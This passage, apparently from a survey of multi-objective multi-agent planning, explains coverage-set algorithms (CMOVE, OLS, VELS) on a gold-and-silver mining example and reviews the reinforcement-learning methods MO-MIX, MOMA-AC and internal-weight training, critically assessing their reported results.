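When the prices are unknown, the best reply may depend on them, so the algorithm has to record a set of replies. Rollón and Larrosa published such an algorithm in 2006. It keeps every reply that no other reply Pareto-dominates and returns a PCS. Roijers and colleagues call it PMOVE in the 2015 paper that contains the gold and silver problem. Their modified version, convex multi-objective variable elimination (CMOVE), keeps only replies that are best for some weight vector and returns a CCS.

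CMOVE solves the gold and silver problem as follows:

| Agent removed | What its neighbour plays | Candidate vectors | Kept | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 3 | Agent 2 plays D | (3, 1), (1, 3) | (3, 1), (1, 3) | None |
| Agent 3 | Agent 2 plays B | (0, 0), (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Agent 2 | Agent 1 plays D | (7, 2), (5, 4), (1, 1) | (7, 2), (5, 4) | (1, 1) |
| Agent 2 | Agent 1 plays B | (4, 3), (2, 5), (4, 7) | (4, 7) | (4, 3), (2, 5) |
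| Agent 1 | No neighbours left | (7, 2), (5, 4), (4, 7) | (7, 2), (4, 7) | (5, 4) |

Each candidate for agent 2 is the sum of the reward that agents 1 and 2 earn together and a vector recorded for agent 3. If agent 1 plays D and agent 2 replies with D, they earn (4, 1), and adding agent 3's two recorded vectors, (3, 1) and (1, 3), gives (7, 2) and (5, 4). If agent 2 replies with B instead, they earn (0, 0), and adding agent 3's vector (1, 1) gives (1, 1).

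The algorithm never computes the totals for DBD and BBD, because both require agent 3 to answer B with D, which the first elimination has already ruled out. In a larger graph, when CMOVE prunes a reply early, it rules out a very large number of joint actions that contain that reply.

DDB, which gives (5, 4), remains until the last step because the earlier comparison fixes agent 1's action at D. Among the joint actions in which agent 1 plays D, DDB is best for an owner who puts less than half the weight on gold. BBB enters the comparison only when agent 1 can also play B.

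### Testing whether a vector is ever best

To decide which vectors to prune, CMOVE uses a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Given a candidate v and the vectors kept so far, it looks for the weights that give v the largest lead x:

maximise x

subject to w · (v − v′) ≥ x for every kept vector v′

and w₁ + … + w_d = 1, with no negative weights

If the largest x is zero or less, v doesn't beat all the kept vectors at any weights, so the algorithm removes it. If x is positive, v beats all the kept vectors at the weights w, but a vector that the algorithm hasn't examined yet may be even better. The algorithm therefore keeps whichever remaining vector is best at w.

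Suppose the algorithm examines (5, 4) first in the final elimination. It has kept no vectors yet, so it can use any weights. At equal weights the best vector is (4, 7), so the algorithm keeps it. It then tests (5, 4) against (4, 7) and finds the largest lead, 1, when all the weight is on gold. But (7, 2) is the best vector at that weight, so the algorithm keeps it as well. The third test compares (5, 4) with both kept vectors. Its largest lead over both is now negative, x = −0.5 at a gold weight of 5/8, so the algorithm removes it.

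A linear program takes longer than a pairwise comparison, so before running any, the algorithm first removes every vector that another one Pareto-dominates.

A planner who knows something about the prices can add it to the constraints. If gold's weight is known to be at least 0.7, (1, 3) is never better than (3, 1), so the first elimination prunes (1, 3). DDB then never appears among the candidates, and the algorithm ends with only DDD.

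### Why elimination loses nothing

CMOVE prunes vectors before it knows what the rest of the team will add to them. This is safe because linear utility can be applied to each payoff table separately:

w · u(a) = w · u¹(a₁, a₂) + w · u²(a₂, a₃)

When CMOVE removes agent i, it divides the tables into those that involve agent i and those that don't. For any weight vector w, the best total utility is

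max over the other agents' actions of [ w · (tables without i) + max over aᵢ of w · (tables with i) ]

The inner maximum depends only on what agent i's neighbours do. For each combination of their actions, CMOVE keeps a local CCS, which contains, for every w, a vector that attains this maximum. Eliminating agent i therefore leaves the best total utility unchanged for every w. Repeating the argument for each agent shows that the final set is a CCS of the whole problem.

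The argument fails for the jeweller, whose utility is the smaller of the two amounts. When agent 2 plays D, agent 3's two replies yield (3, 1) and (1, 3), both worth 1 to the jeweller. After agents 1 and 2 add their (4, 1), the totals are (7, 2) and (5, 4), worth 2 and 4. An algorithm that kept only one of the two replies could therefore have kept the wrong one. PMOVE avoids this error because it discards only Pareto-dominated vectors, and a vector that Pareto-dominates another still does so after the same amount is added to both.

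### Searching through the weights

Optimistic linear support (OLS), also from the 2015 paper, instead picks a weight vector, solves the problem for those weights with an ordinary single-objective method, and uses the solution to choose the next weights to try.

For the gold and silver problem, OLS starts at the two extremes. With all the weight on gold, the best joint action is DDD, and with all the weight on silver, it is BBB. If w is the weight on gold, their utilities are 2 + 5w and 7 − 3w, which cross at w = 5/8, where both equal 5.125. OLS solves the problem again at this corner weight. The best utility there is still 5.125, so OLS stops with {DDD, BBB} after three calls to the solver.

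The solver can stop because no other joint action can be better than DDD at a gold weight between 5/8 and 1. For any other joint action, its utility minus DDD's is a straight line in w. The solver has shown that this difference isn't positive at 5/8 or at 1, so it can't be positive anywhere between them. The same reasoning applies to BBB between 0 and 5/8. Cheng proved in 1988 that, for any number of objectives, the largest possible improvement to an incomplete set is always at one of its corner weights.

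Cheng's original method was for POMDPs, where state probabilities take the place of weights. It is slow when there are many states, as there usually are in a POMDP. But each POMDP state corresponds to an objective here, and many teams have only a few objectives.

Roijers and colleagues illustrate OLS with another problem, in which it does find a new vector at a corner. Solving at the extreme weights gives (1, 8) and (7, 2), which cross at equal weights, where both have a utility of 4.5. Solving at equal weights gives (5, 6), which has a utility of 5.5 there. This creates two new corners, at weights of 1/3 and 2/3 on the first objective. Neither gives a new vector, so OLS stops after five calls with three vectors. It never computes the problem's seven other value vectors.

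### Stopping early with a known error

Before it finishes, OLS can calculate the most that any missing vectors could improve the solution. In the gold and silver problem, the first two calls show that no joint action yields more than 7 gold or more than 7 silver. At best, a joint action could yield (7, 7), which would be worth 7 at the corner. DDD and BBB are worth 5.125 there, so the largest possible loss is 1.875, or about 27% of 7. A planner who accepts an error of 30% can skip the third call, and in this case the actual loss is zero.

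OLS always solves next at the corner with the largest possible relative loss. In the example with (5, 6), this loss is 40% after the first two calls, because a vector of (7, 8) could still exist and would be worth 7.5 at equal weights, while the known vectors are worth 4.5. The third call shows that no vector is worth more than 5.5 at equal weights. This rules out (7, 8) and reduces the largest possible loss to about 11%, at a weight of 2/3 on the first objective.

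If OLS stops at this point, the planner knows that no user with linear utility will lose more than 11%, whatever their weights. Roijers and colleagues use ε for the error a planner will accept and call the resulting set an ε-CCS.

*Multi-objective Influence Diagrams* (2012) uses elimination with an error bound on problems that mix decisions with chance events. Its algorithm computes a set that approximates the best value vectors to within a tolerance ε. If there are t variables to eliminate, it allows 1/t of the tolerance at each step, which keeps the total error within ε.

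### Putting variable elimination inside

OLS works with any exact single-objective solver. If the solver lists every joint action, OLS is as impractical for large teams as flattening. Variable elimination linear support (VELS) uses variable elimination as the solver, so each solver call exploits the coordination graph.

VELS needs one call to find each vector in the CCS and one to check each corner between them. The gold and silver problem has two vectors and one corner, so it needs three calls. With two objectives there are always fewer corners than vectors, and with three there are about twice as many corners as vectors. With more than three, the number of corners can grow much faster than the number of vectors.

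VELS also needs less memory than CMOVE. The variable elimination in VELS stores one number for each combination of neighbours' actions, while CMOVE stores a set of vectors. When Roijers and colleagues limited memory to one kilobyte, PMOVE could handle 30 agents, CMOVE 40 and VELS 65. For larger teams, they replaced variable elimination with a tree search that stores very little. The search took 106 seconds for 65 agents, 51 times as long as VELS, but they could not generate a problem that made it run out of memory.

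### How the methods performed in 2015

Roijers and colleagues compared the algorithms on random graphs and on a version of the mining problem. To make a random graph, they linked every pair of agents with a payoff table, then removed tables at random until there were about 1.5 per agent, keeping the graph connected. They drew each payoff at random between 0 and 10.

The size of the sets made the biggest difference with five objectives. For 10 agents, the PCS averaged 230 vectors and the CCS averaged 65. For 30 agents, the averages were 51,745 and 1,575. CMOVE was slower than PMOVE on small problems because solving linear programs takes time, but with 28 agents it averaged 228 seconds and PMOVE averaged 1,650. Smaller local sets leave fewer sums to compute at the next elimination, so the savings build up.

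In the mining problem, each village has two to five workers, and its van can reach two to four mines. Each mine has its own yield of gold and silver per worker, and every worker at a mine raises everyone's output there by 3%. With ten workers, each produces about a third more than the basic yield (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34), so it matters which vans go to the same mine.

These are the average times with two objectives:

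| Problem | Agents | Method | Error allowed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph | 85 | CMOVE | None | 74 seconds |
| Random graph | 110 | VELS | None | 71 seconds |
| Random graph | 110 | VELS | 0.1% | 5.7 seconds |
| Random graph | 110 | VELS | 1% | 1.3 seconds |
| Mining | 160 | CMOVE | None | 22 seconds |
| Mining | 250 | VELS | None | 4.2 seconds |
| Mining | 500 | VELS | None | 30 seconds |
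| Mining | 1,000 | VELS | None | 218 seconds |

Allowing a small error saves so much time because many vectors in a CCS are only slightly better than their neighbours. For 110 agents on random graphs, the full CCS had 44.5 vectors on average, while the set with an error of 1% had 5.5. The smaller set is also much easier for a person to compare.

The VELS experiments ran on an ordinary processor with 4 GB of memory. The same programs would run faster on a current machine, but their running time would still grow in the same way with problem size.

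### What makes a problem too hard

The main obstacle is the induced width, because the computation needed for each elimination grows exponentially with it. VELS could handle 1,000 vans because the villages lie in a row along a mountain range and each van reaches only a few mines, which keeps the induced width at about 4 however long the row is. In the random graphs, the induced width rose from 3.1 with 10 agents to 6.0 with 30, and the running time of CMOVE grew exponentially with the size of the team.

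Geography can have the same effect. Roijers and colleagues also placed villages on a square grid, where the induced width is at least the length of a side. A thousand villages would need a grid of about 32 by 32, so with two actions per van, variable elimination would have to consider more than four billion combinations in a single step.

More objectives are a particular problem for VELS. On random graphs with 25 agents, exact VELS was faster than CMOVE with two or three objectives. With four, VELS was more than 20 times faster if it could make an error of 10%. With five, it was slower than CMOVE even with that allowance. Accepting an error also saves less when there are more objectives:

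| Objectives | Vectors in the exact CCS | Vectors with 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 68.8 | 34.8 |
| 4 | 295.1 | 221.7 |

A planner with many agents and two or three objectives should therefore start with VELS, and one with five or more objectives should start with CMOVE.

### Later methods for one-shot problems

OLS can't find every vector in a PCS, because some of them, like DDB, aren't the best for any weights. In *Bi-Objective Discrete Graphical Model Optimization*, Buchet, Allouche and colleagues (2024) add a second phase to find these vectors. They study graphical models, which have the same form as coordination graphs, with variables in place of agents and values in place of actions.

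The first phase of their method works much like OLS with two objectives. In the gold and silver problem, it would find DDD and BBB and confirm that no joint action is better at the corner weight. The second phase searches the gap between them by maximising gold among the joint actions with more than 2 and less than 7 units of silver, which gives DDB, with 5 gold and 4 silver. It then looks for a joint action with more than 4 gold and between 4 and 7 silver, finds none, and stops with the full PCS.

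Buchet and colleagues took 26 problems with 225 to 1,997 variables from a 2022 competition and solved them all, in an average of 23.8 seconds on one processor core. The result is impressive for exact Pareto sets, but the problems were relatively favourable. The researchers had selected ones that their solver could already handle with one objective in under ten minutes, and they created the second objective by adding random noise to the first. The final sets contained only 14 solutions on average.

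A set of protein design problems was harder. The objectives were to minimise a protein's energy score and the number of different amino acids in it. Each protein had 42 to 100 positions, with 20 options at each. The method completed 66 of the 109 problems within an hour.

When the method runs out of time, it still bounds what is missing by measuring the area in which undiscovered solutions could lie, as a share of the area between the two extreme solutions. On 20 problems of choosing which of 300 items to pack, it never finished, but the remaining area averaged less than 0.3%. The same two-phase method completed all 20 when Buchet and colleagues used the commercial solver CPLEX inside it, so the choice of inner solver matters as much here as in OLS.

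For their work on wind farms, Hayes and colleagues adapted elimination to ESR. Their algorithm has the same steps as CMOVE, but it records whole distributions of returns and prunes those that another distribution ESR-dominates. The largest farm they tested had ten turbines with five angles each, giving nearly ten million joint actions. They left an analysis of how much computation the algorithm needs to later work, so the tests don't show how far the method scales.

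### Acting over many steps

These methods all choose a single joint action. In a sequential problem, agents that share no payoff table can still affect each other through the state. *Convex Coverage Set Methods for Multi-Objective Collaborative Decision Making* (Roijers, 2014) gives the example of road maintenance, where work at one junction changes traffic at distant junctions. A coordination graph for immediate rewards therefore doesn't show which agents affect each other at later steps.

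OLS still works, because it only needs a method that can plan for fixed weights. Roijers and colleagues had applied it to road maintenance by treating the team as a single agent and using existing planners, including approximate ones. But Roijers concluded that this doesn't scale to large teams. One alternative Roijers proposed was to treat each time step as a separate coordination graph and solve it with CMOVE or VELS.

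Some sequential problems have structure that lets them be solved without flattening. *Solving Transition-Independent Multi-agent MDPs with Sparse Interactions* (2015) considers teams in which each agent's actions change only its own part of the state, so agents interact only through rewards. For each agent, its algorithm builds a compact graph of possible returns that groups the other agents' actions that lead to the same reward. The method handles only one objective, but OLS could use it as the inner solver.

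Recent exact methods have made more progress with a single decision-maker. In *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) allow randomised policies, so the possible value vectors form a solid shape with flat sides, and each corner is the value of a deterministic policy. They prove that two corners joined by an edge almost always belong to policies that differ in only one state. Their algorithm solves the problem once, for any positive weights, and then moves from corner to corner by changing the action in one state at a time. After that first solution, it only has to evaluate policies, which takes much less computation than solving a new planning problem at every step, as OLS does.

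OLS slowed down sharply in tests as the problems grew and the new algorithm did not, but the problems had only five or eight states. The number of neighbouring policies is also an obstacle for a team. With S states and A actions, each policy has S × (A − 1) neighbours. If the algorithm treats a team of thirty agents with two actions each as a single agent, A is the number of joint actions, which is more than a billion. A one-shot problem has only one state, so every joint action is a neighbour of every other, and the algorithm has to list them all.

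Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove similar results for long-run averages. They also show that a decision-maker can reach any point on an edge by randomising in only one state, and they give a formula for the probabilities. A team using this result would need shared randomness only in that state. In their example, a sensor with limited energy must decide when to transmit its measurements. Every corner policy transmits once some threshold is reached, so they could compute the exact front without solving a planning problem.

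A coverage set can be too large to store, however good the algorithm that computes it. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) gives an example with d stages, where at each stage the decision-maker can take or refuse one unit of a different objective. If weights can be negative, so that users may want to avoid some objectives, each combination of choices is the single best one for some user. The coverage set must then contain all 2^d combinations, which is more than a billion policies for thirty stages.

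The paper's alternative is to store only the first actions that might be needed and plan the rest once the weights are known. In the example, a single first action is enough for every user. This moves some computation to execution time, so it suits teams that can keep planning as they act. It saves nothing for the mining company, because its plan each morning is a single joint action.

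## Learning coverage sets by reinforcement learning

Exact methods need a description of the problem, such as payoff tables or the probability of every change of state, which teams of robots or drones often lack. These teams can instead use reinforcement learning, in which agents try actions, observe the rewards and gradually favour the actions that work better. This produces only an approximate coverage set, because the agents may never try the joint policies that would be best for some users.

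### One policy per weight vector, or one for all weights

The simplest way to learn a coverage set, called outer-loop training, is to pick a list of weight vectors and train a separate joint policy for each. Fixed weights turn every reward vector into a single number, so an ordinary learning method for teams is enough. Outer-loop training resembles optimistic linear support, except that a learner replaces the exact solver and the researcher usually fixes the weights in advance.

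Alternatively, one policy can take the weights as an input. Agent i then chooses its action from its observation oᵢ and the weight vector w:

aᵢ = πᵢ(oᵢ, w)

To train a preference-conditioned policy, the program draws new weights for each run. Afterwards, a user can enter any weights and get the matching behaviour. Training doesn't produce a list of the coverage set. To make one, the planner enters many weight vectors, measures the value vector of each resulting joint policy and discards the dominated policies.

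A single policy can learn about one set of weights while training for another. Suppose the mining team happens to play BBB while training for an owner who wants gold. The result, (4, 7), is poor for that owner but useful for one who wants silver. If a separate policy were trained for each set of weights, each run would have to discover BBB independently.

All the agents must receive the same weights when they act, or they may combine parts of different plans.

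### Training together and acting separately

When several agents learn at once, the results of each agent's actions depend on its teammates' behaviour, which keeps changing. Many methods for teams therefore use central training with separate execution. Each agent has an actor, which chooses its actions from local information. During training, a network called a critic takes in what all the agents observe and do, and estimates the return. These estimates guide changes to the actors, and the agents no longer need the critic once training ends.

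A shared reward also creates the credit assignment problem. Suppose the owner wants only silver and the team changes from DDB to BBD. Silver rises from 4 to 6, so every agent's change looks like an improvement. But agent 3 made a mistake, because the team would have produced 7 if agent 3 had kept playing B. An agent can even learn to contribute almost nothing, because its teammates' work still brings it a high reward.

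Counterfactual credit addresses this by asking what would have happened if one agent had acted differently while the others did the same. The critic averages its estimates over the actions that the agent might have taken under its current policy, then subtracts this average from the estimate for the actual joint action a:

creditᵢ = Q(a) − average of Q over agent i's possible actions

Suppose agent 3 currently plays D and B equally often. When the others play B, its D leads to (3, 6) and its B to (4, 7), which average (3.5, 6.5). Its credit for D is therefore (−0.5, −0.5), so it should play D less often whatever the weights. When the others play D, its credit for D is (7, 2) − (6, 3) = (1, −1), which is good for gold and bad for silver.

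This method doesn't ensure that agents change together when they need to. If the team has settled on DDD at a gold weight of 0.6, counterfactual credit favors each agent staying with D, even though BBB is better.

### Hypervolume and expected utility

Researchers usually compare learned sets by two measures. The first, hypervolume, is the size of the region between a fixed reference point and the value vectors in the set. With two objectives, this size is an area. If the reference point is (0, 0), DDD covers a rectangle with area 7 × 2 = 14 and BBB covers one with area 4 × 7 = 28. The rectangles overlap in an area of 8, so the set {DDD, BBB} has a hypervolume of 14 + 28 − 8 = 34.

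The second measure, expected utility, is the average over possible weights of what a user gets from the best policy in the set C:

EU(C) = average over w of [ max over π ∈ C of w · V(π) ]

If every gold weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely, {DDD, BBB} has an expected utility of 6.0625.

Adding DDB raises the hypervolume from 34 to 36 but leaves expected utility unchanged, because no user with linear utility needs DDB. Hypervolume can therefore increase when we add policies that belong in a Pareto coverage set but not in a convex one.

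The choice of reference point can reverse a comparison between the same policies. With the reference point at (0, 0), BBB alone scores twice as much as DDD alone. Moving it to (0, −10) gives DDD a score of 7 × 12 = 84 and BBB only 4 × 17 = 68.

Expected utility can hide large losses for a few users. A set that contains only BBB scores 5.5, about 91% of the best possible score, but an owner who wants only gold gets 4 units instead of 7. The measure also depends on which weights the researcher considers likely.

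Some papers also report sparsity, the average squared distance between neighbouring value vectors. Low sparsity means the vectors are close together, but they may all be in one corner of the objective space and leave most trade-offs uncovered. Counting the policies in a set has a similar weakness, since a set can contain many poor ones.

### MO-MIX and MOMAland

*MO-MIX* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), first published in 2023, is an early method for learning a whole coverage set with a team. Each agent has a preference-conditioned network that estimates a value for every action and every objective. The preference weights are only two numbers among many inputs, so the method copies them several times to keep them from having too little effect on the estimates. A mixing network then combines the agents' estimates into a team estimate, with a separate track for each objective.

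Each track is monotonic, meaning a higher estimate from one agent never lowers the team's estimate. This lets the agents choose actions separately, but it limits what the network can represent. In the gold and silver problem, agent 1 produces more gold with D than with B if agent 2 plays D, but more with B if agent 2 plays B. A monotonic track must rank agent 1's two actions the same way in both cases, so it can't reproduce these payoffs exactly.

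Hu and colleagues also conclude that the team's weighted estimate is highest when each agent maximises its own. That follows with one objective, but monotonic tracks don't guarantee it with several. Suppose the weights are equal and an agent's estimates are (3, 0) for one action and (0, 4) for another. The agent prefers the second action, which is worth 2 instead of 1.5. If the first track doubles its input and the second leaves its input unchanged, the team's estimates are (6, 0) and (0, 4), and the team should prefer the first action.

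Despite these limits, MO-MIX did well compared with training policies separately. In the main test, three simulated agents had to stay close to three landmarks without crowding together. The comparison method trained 41 separate joint policies using QMIX, a single-objective method with the same kind of mixing network.

| Method | Training episodes | Hypervolume | Undominated policies |
|---|---|---|---|
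| **MO-MIX** | 75,000 | 11,081 | 40.4 |
| **QMIX, 41 weight vectors** | 1,025,000 | 9,448 | 17 |
| **QMIX, 101 weight vectors** | 2,525,000 | 9,792 | 21 |

Training QMIX for more weights barely improved its results. According to Hu and colleagues, some trade-offs are harder to learn than others, and separate runs often converged on the same easy ones. To address this, MO-MIX finds where its current set is sparse and trains on those weights more often. Removing this feature made all the measures worse. MO-MIX also had an 18% higher hypervolume in a battle from the video game StarCraft II, where the objectives were to attack and to escape.

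Hu and colleagues had to adapt existing tasks because the field had no standard ones. *MOMAland* (2024) provides tasks with vector rewards, including drones that escort a moving target and walkers that carry a package together. Wang and colleagues call it the first benchmark in the field. They say that its approach, which applies fixed weights and then uses a standard team method, requires new training for each weight vector.

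Hypervolumes are comparable only when the objectives and the reference point are the same. Several papers use a task called Spread, but its second objective is to keep the agents apart in MO-MIX and to save energy in later work by Xia and Herrmann.

### Robots with several controllers

MO-MIX chooses from a short list of actions, so it doesn't suit a robot that can apply any amount of force to a joint. Callaghan, Mason and Mannion (2025) extended preference-conditioned policies to continuous actions in *MOMA-AC*. They divided the joints of simulated robots among one to six agents, each observing only its own joints and those next to them. A central critic estimates the team's return on each objective. For two of the three robots, the objectives are to move fast and use little effort.

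The table shows the results for a running robot called HalfCheetah with six agents. Each figure is an average over ten training runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Method | Expected utility | Undominated policies |
|---|---|---|
| **MOMA-AC with two critics** | 1,638 (587) | 19.7 |
| **Separate training for each weight vector** | 1,162 (337) | 2.3 |
| **Independent preference-conditioned agents** | 576 (237) | 21.3 |
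| **MOMA-AC with one critic** | 108 (341) | 8.5 |

The independent agents found the most policies but reached only about a third of the expected utility of the best method. Learners tend to favour actions whose value they have overestimated, so the version with two critics trains two separate estimates and uses the lower one. On a hopping robot, the single critic overestimated utility by 62.6 on average, while the pair underestimated it by 3.7.

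Callaghan and colleagues found no significant change in the performance of the two-critic version as the number of agents rose, but the results varied so much between runs that they could have missed a moderate decline. The robot also stays the same size, so adding agents gives each of them fewer joints to control. This differs from adding vans to a fleet, which makes the whole fleet larger.

### Can one network cover every trade-off?

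A preference-conditioned policy must produce very different behaviour for different weights. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* reports that existing policies of this kind often fail to recover the whole Pareto front, for two reasons. Combining the objectives too early makes training signals interfere with one another, and the network may produce nearly the same behaviour for different weights.

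Linear utility adds another difficulty because the best policy can change abruptly. In the gold and silver problem, it switches from BBB to DDD at a gold weight of 5/8, and trying more weights doesn't reveal any trade-offs in between.

Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, avoid these jumps for a single agent. Their method uses a smoothed version of the Tchebycheff function. Without the smoothing, and with an ideal point of (7, 7), the best policy keeps the larger of these two weighted shortfalls as small as possible:

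w₁(7 − gold) and w₂(7 − silver)

If a shared random signal lets the team mix DDD and BBB, equal weights lead it to the jeweller's mixture, which uses DDD 37.5% of the time. Raising gold's weight to 0.6 increases DDD's share to about 47%. The trade-off now changes gradually with the weights.

For problems with finitely many states and actions, Kubo and colleagues prove that each set of positive weights gives exactly one value vector on the Pareto front, and that every vector on the front is optimal for some set of positive weights. The vector changes continuously with the weights as long as none gets too close to zero. They do not prove this for neural networks, but their network had the best average hypervolume rank on eight single-agent tasks.

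The proof relies on a single agent's randomised policies producing a convex set of value vectors. This set may not be convex for a team whose members randomise separately, so the result doesn't automatically apply to such a team.

### Xia and Herrmann's experiments

Xia and Herrmann give each agent its own internal weights during training, in addition to the weights that represent the user's priorities. For each set of team weights, training repeats the following steps:

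1. The agents act, and a central critic gives each agent a separate credit for each objective.
2. Each agent combines its credits using its internal weights, and the result determines how its policy changes.
3. The agents act again with their new policies, and the method evaluates their actions using the team weights.
4. The method adjusts the internal weights in the direction that would have made the policy change better for the team.

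In the static version, each agent has one set of internal weights, which training adjusts. In the dynamic version, another network uses what the agent has observed to produce new internal weights at every step.

The experiments use four tasks with simulated particles. In Spread, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. In Formation, they must space themselves evenly around a circle, and in Line they must do so along a line. In Reference, each of two agents knows only the other's destination, so they have to exchange messages. The second objective is always to save energy, and in Reference each part of a message also uses energy.

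Every method had 5 million steps per task in each training run. All except MO-MIX divided these steps equally among 21 sets of team weights, or about 238,000 steps per set. The five comparison methods were independent learners, two versions with a central critic but no individual credit, one with separate credit for each objective, and MO-MIX. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the hypervolume over three training runs.

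| Task | Independent learners | Objective-wise credit alone | Full dynamic method | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spread** | 1222.55 ± 15.43 | 1570.08 ± 8.61 | 1594.55 ± 20.34 | 24.47 |
| **Formation** | 1359.53 ± 10.20 | 2178.79 ± 23.31 | 2196.13 ± 15.76 | 17.34 |
| **Line** | 1245.48 ± 70.17 | 1958.71 ± 26.19 | 1965.89 ± 24.11 | 7.18 |
| **Reference** | 1843.75 ± 24.38 | 2567.07 ± 21.76 | 2587.44 ± 27.99 | 20.37 |

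Most of the improvement over independent learners comes before the agents get internal weights. On Spread, a central critic that takes the joint action as input alone raises hypervolume to 1512.17, and assigning credit separately for each objective raises it to 1570.08. These gains are several times larger than the variation between runs.

The evidence for internal weights is much weaker. On Spread, the gap of 24.47 is larger than either standard deviation, but with three runs per method it is only about 1.9 times its standard error, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. On Formation, the gap is smaller than one of the two standard deviations, and on Line and Reference it is smaller than both. The dynamic method has the best expected utility and hypervolume on all four tasks, so a small real advantage is plausible, but confirming it would take more runs.

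The dynamic method also left larger gaps between policies on Spread. Its sparsity averaged 12.08, compared with 1.20 for objective-wise credit alone, but varied greatly between runs.

MO-MIX scored only 1213.48 on Spread, about the same as the independent learners. Its sparsity of 0.07 reflects a dense group of policies, but they covered few of the possible trade-offs. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that MO-MIX beat separate training with far fewer episodes. Xia and Herrmann suggest that a single network may be harder to train, and point out that MO-MIX had to choose from a short list of movements while the other methods could move freely. The comparison therefore doesn't show that separate training is better in general, especially as Callaghan and colleagues found the opposite on robots.

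### Different weights without disagreement

The method keeps adjusting the agents' internal weights to improve the team's score under the user's weights, so the internal weights don't represent individual utility, though they can look like it. Suppose the user gives task performance a weight of 0.35 and energy 0.65. In Xia and Herrmann's experiments, the agents start with internal weights close to these and then drift apart, so one may come to emphasise the task more than another. The user still judges the team's total results with the weights 0.35 and 0.65.

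A team can therefore train with different weights and still have team utility. The friends choosing a holiday do not have team utility, because each of them will judge the result by their own weights. *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity* (2025) studies agents whose utility functions differ, as the friends' do.

Wang and colleagues use internal weights in a similar way. All their agents share one team reward, which is a single number, such as a bonus for winning. Each agent i also gets a vector of guiding rewards for things like approaching a target or avoiding obstacles. During training, it maximises

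Uᵢ = J_team + pᵢ · Jᵢ

J_team is the expected total team reward, Jᵢ is the vector of expected guiding rewards, and pᵢ contains the agent's internal weights. For any fixed internal weights, the agents play a game with different payoffs, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium. The aim is to find internal weights whose equilibrium maximizes J_team.

The method therefore searches for one joint policy, not a coverage set. The user can't enter new priorities, because a network chooses the internal weights from each agent's observations and is trained to raise the team reward. In the paper's version of Spread, two agents must cover two landmarks, and each landmark has a guiding objective of approaching it. The agents learn to favour different landmarks. The user doesn't choose between them, since the team succeeds only if it covers both.

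Wang and colleagues prove that differences between the internal weights can make the team reward improve faster, at least for small steps. The proof assumes that each agent puts extra weight on the objectives where its own progress helps the team most. It doesn't show that learning will produce such weights.

The method covered both landmarks in every test, while the best comparison method did so 80% of the time. In a driving simulator, a variant of the method completed 69.6% of journeys, compared with 68.6% for the same learning algorithm without coordinated weights. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs. These figures measure success at one goal, so they don't show how well a team would serve users with different priorities.

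To get a coverage set from internal weights, the planner has to repeat the search with different team utilities. Xia and Herrmann do this using their 21 sets of team weights.

### Weights that nobody tested

Even 21 well-chosen weight vectors leave gaps. In the gold and silver problem, a grid with steps of 0.05 includes gold weights of 0.6 and 0.65, where the best joint actions are worth 5.2 and 5.25. If these are the true optima, no joint action can be worth more than their average, 5.225, at the midpoint, 0.625. DDD and BBB are both worth 5.125 there, so the loss from choosing either is at most 0.1.

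A learner can't give this guarantee, because its policies may be suboptimal even at the weights it trained on. At 0.6, for example, it might have settled on DDD and missed BBB. A user can reduce this risk by comparing all the learned policies at the user's own weights instead of automatically taking the one trained for those weights. If training at 0.5 found BBB, the user at 0.6 can choose it. With a preference-conditioned policy, the user can try several inputs and keep the one with the best measured result. Neither method helps if training never found the better policy.

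A regular grid also becomes impractical as objectives are added. With steps of 0.05, the number of weight vectors grows as follows:

| Objectives | Weight vectors | Training steps for each, from 5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 238,095 |
| 3 | 231 | 21,645 |
| 4 | 1,771 | 2,823 |
| 5 | 10,626 | 471 |

With five objectives, each joint policy would get fewer than 19 training episodes of 25 steps. A preference-conditioned policy avoids dividing the training steps between policies, but Callaghan and colleagues expect that drawing weights uniformly at random will also become inefficient.

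The experiments with MO-MIX, MOMA-AC and internal team weights all used two objectives and linear utility. The tests of MOMA-AC had at most six agents, and those of Xia and Herrmann had at most three. These experiments don't show how well the methods would work for a mint that needs at least 5 units of gold, or for a company with hundreds of vans.

They also compare learned sets only with other learned sets, so the top-ranked method may still miss much of what the team could achieve. The mining problem would allow a more direct test, because variable elimination linear support can compute its exact convex coverage set for 1,000 vans in a few minutes. Researchers could train a team on the same problem and measure how much utility each user loses by using the learned set instead of the exact one.
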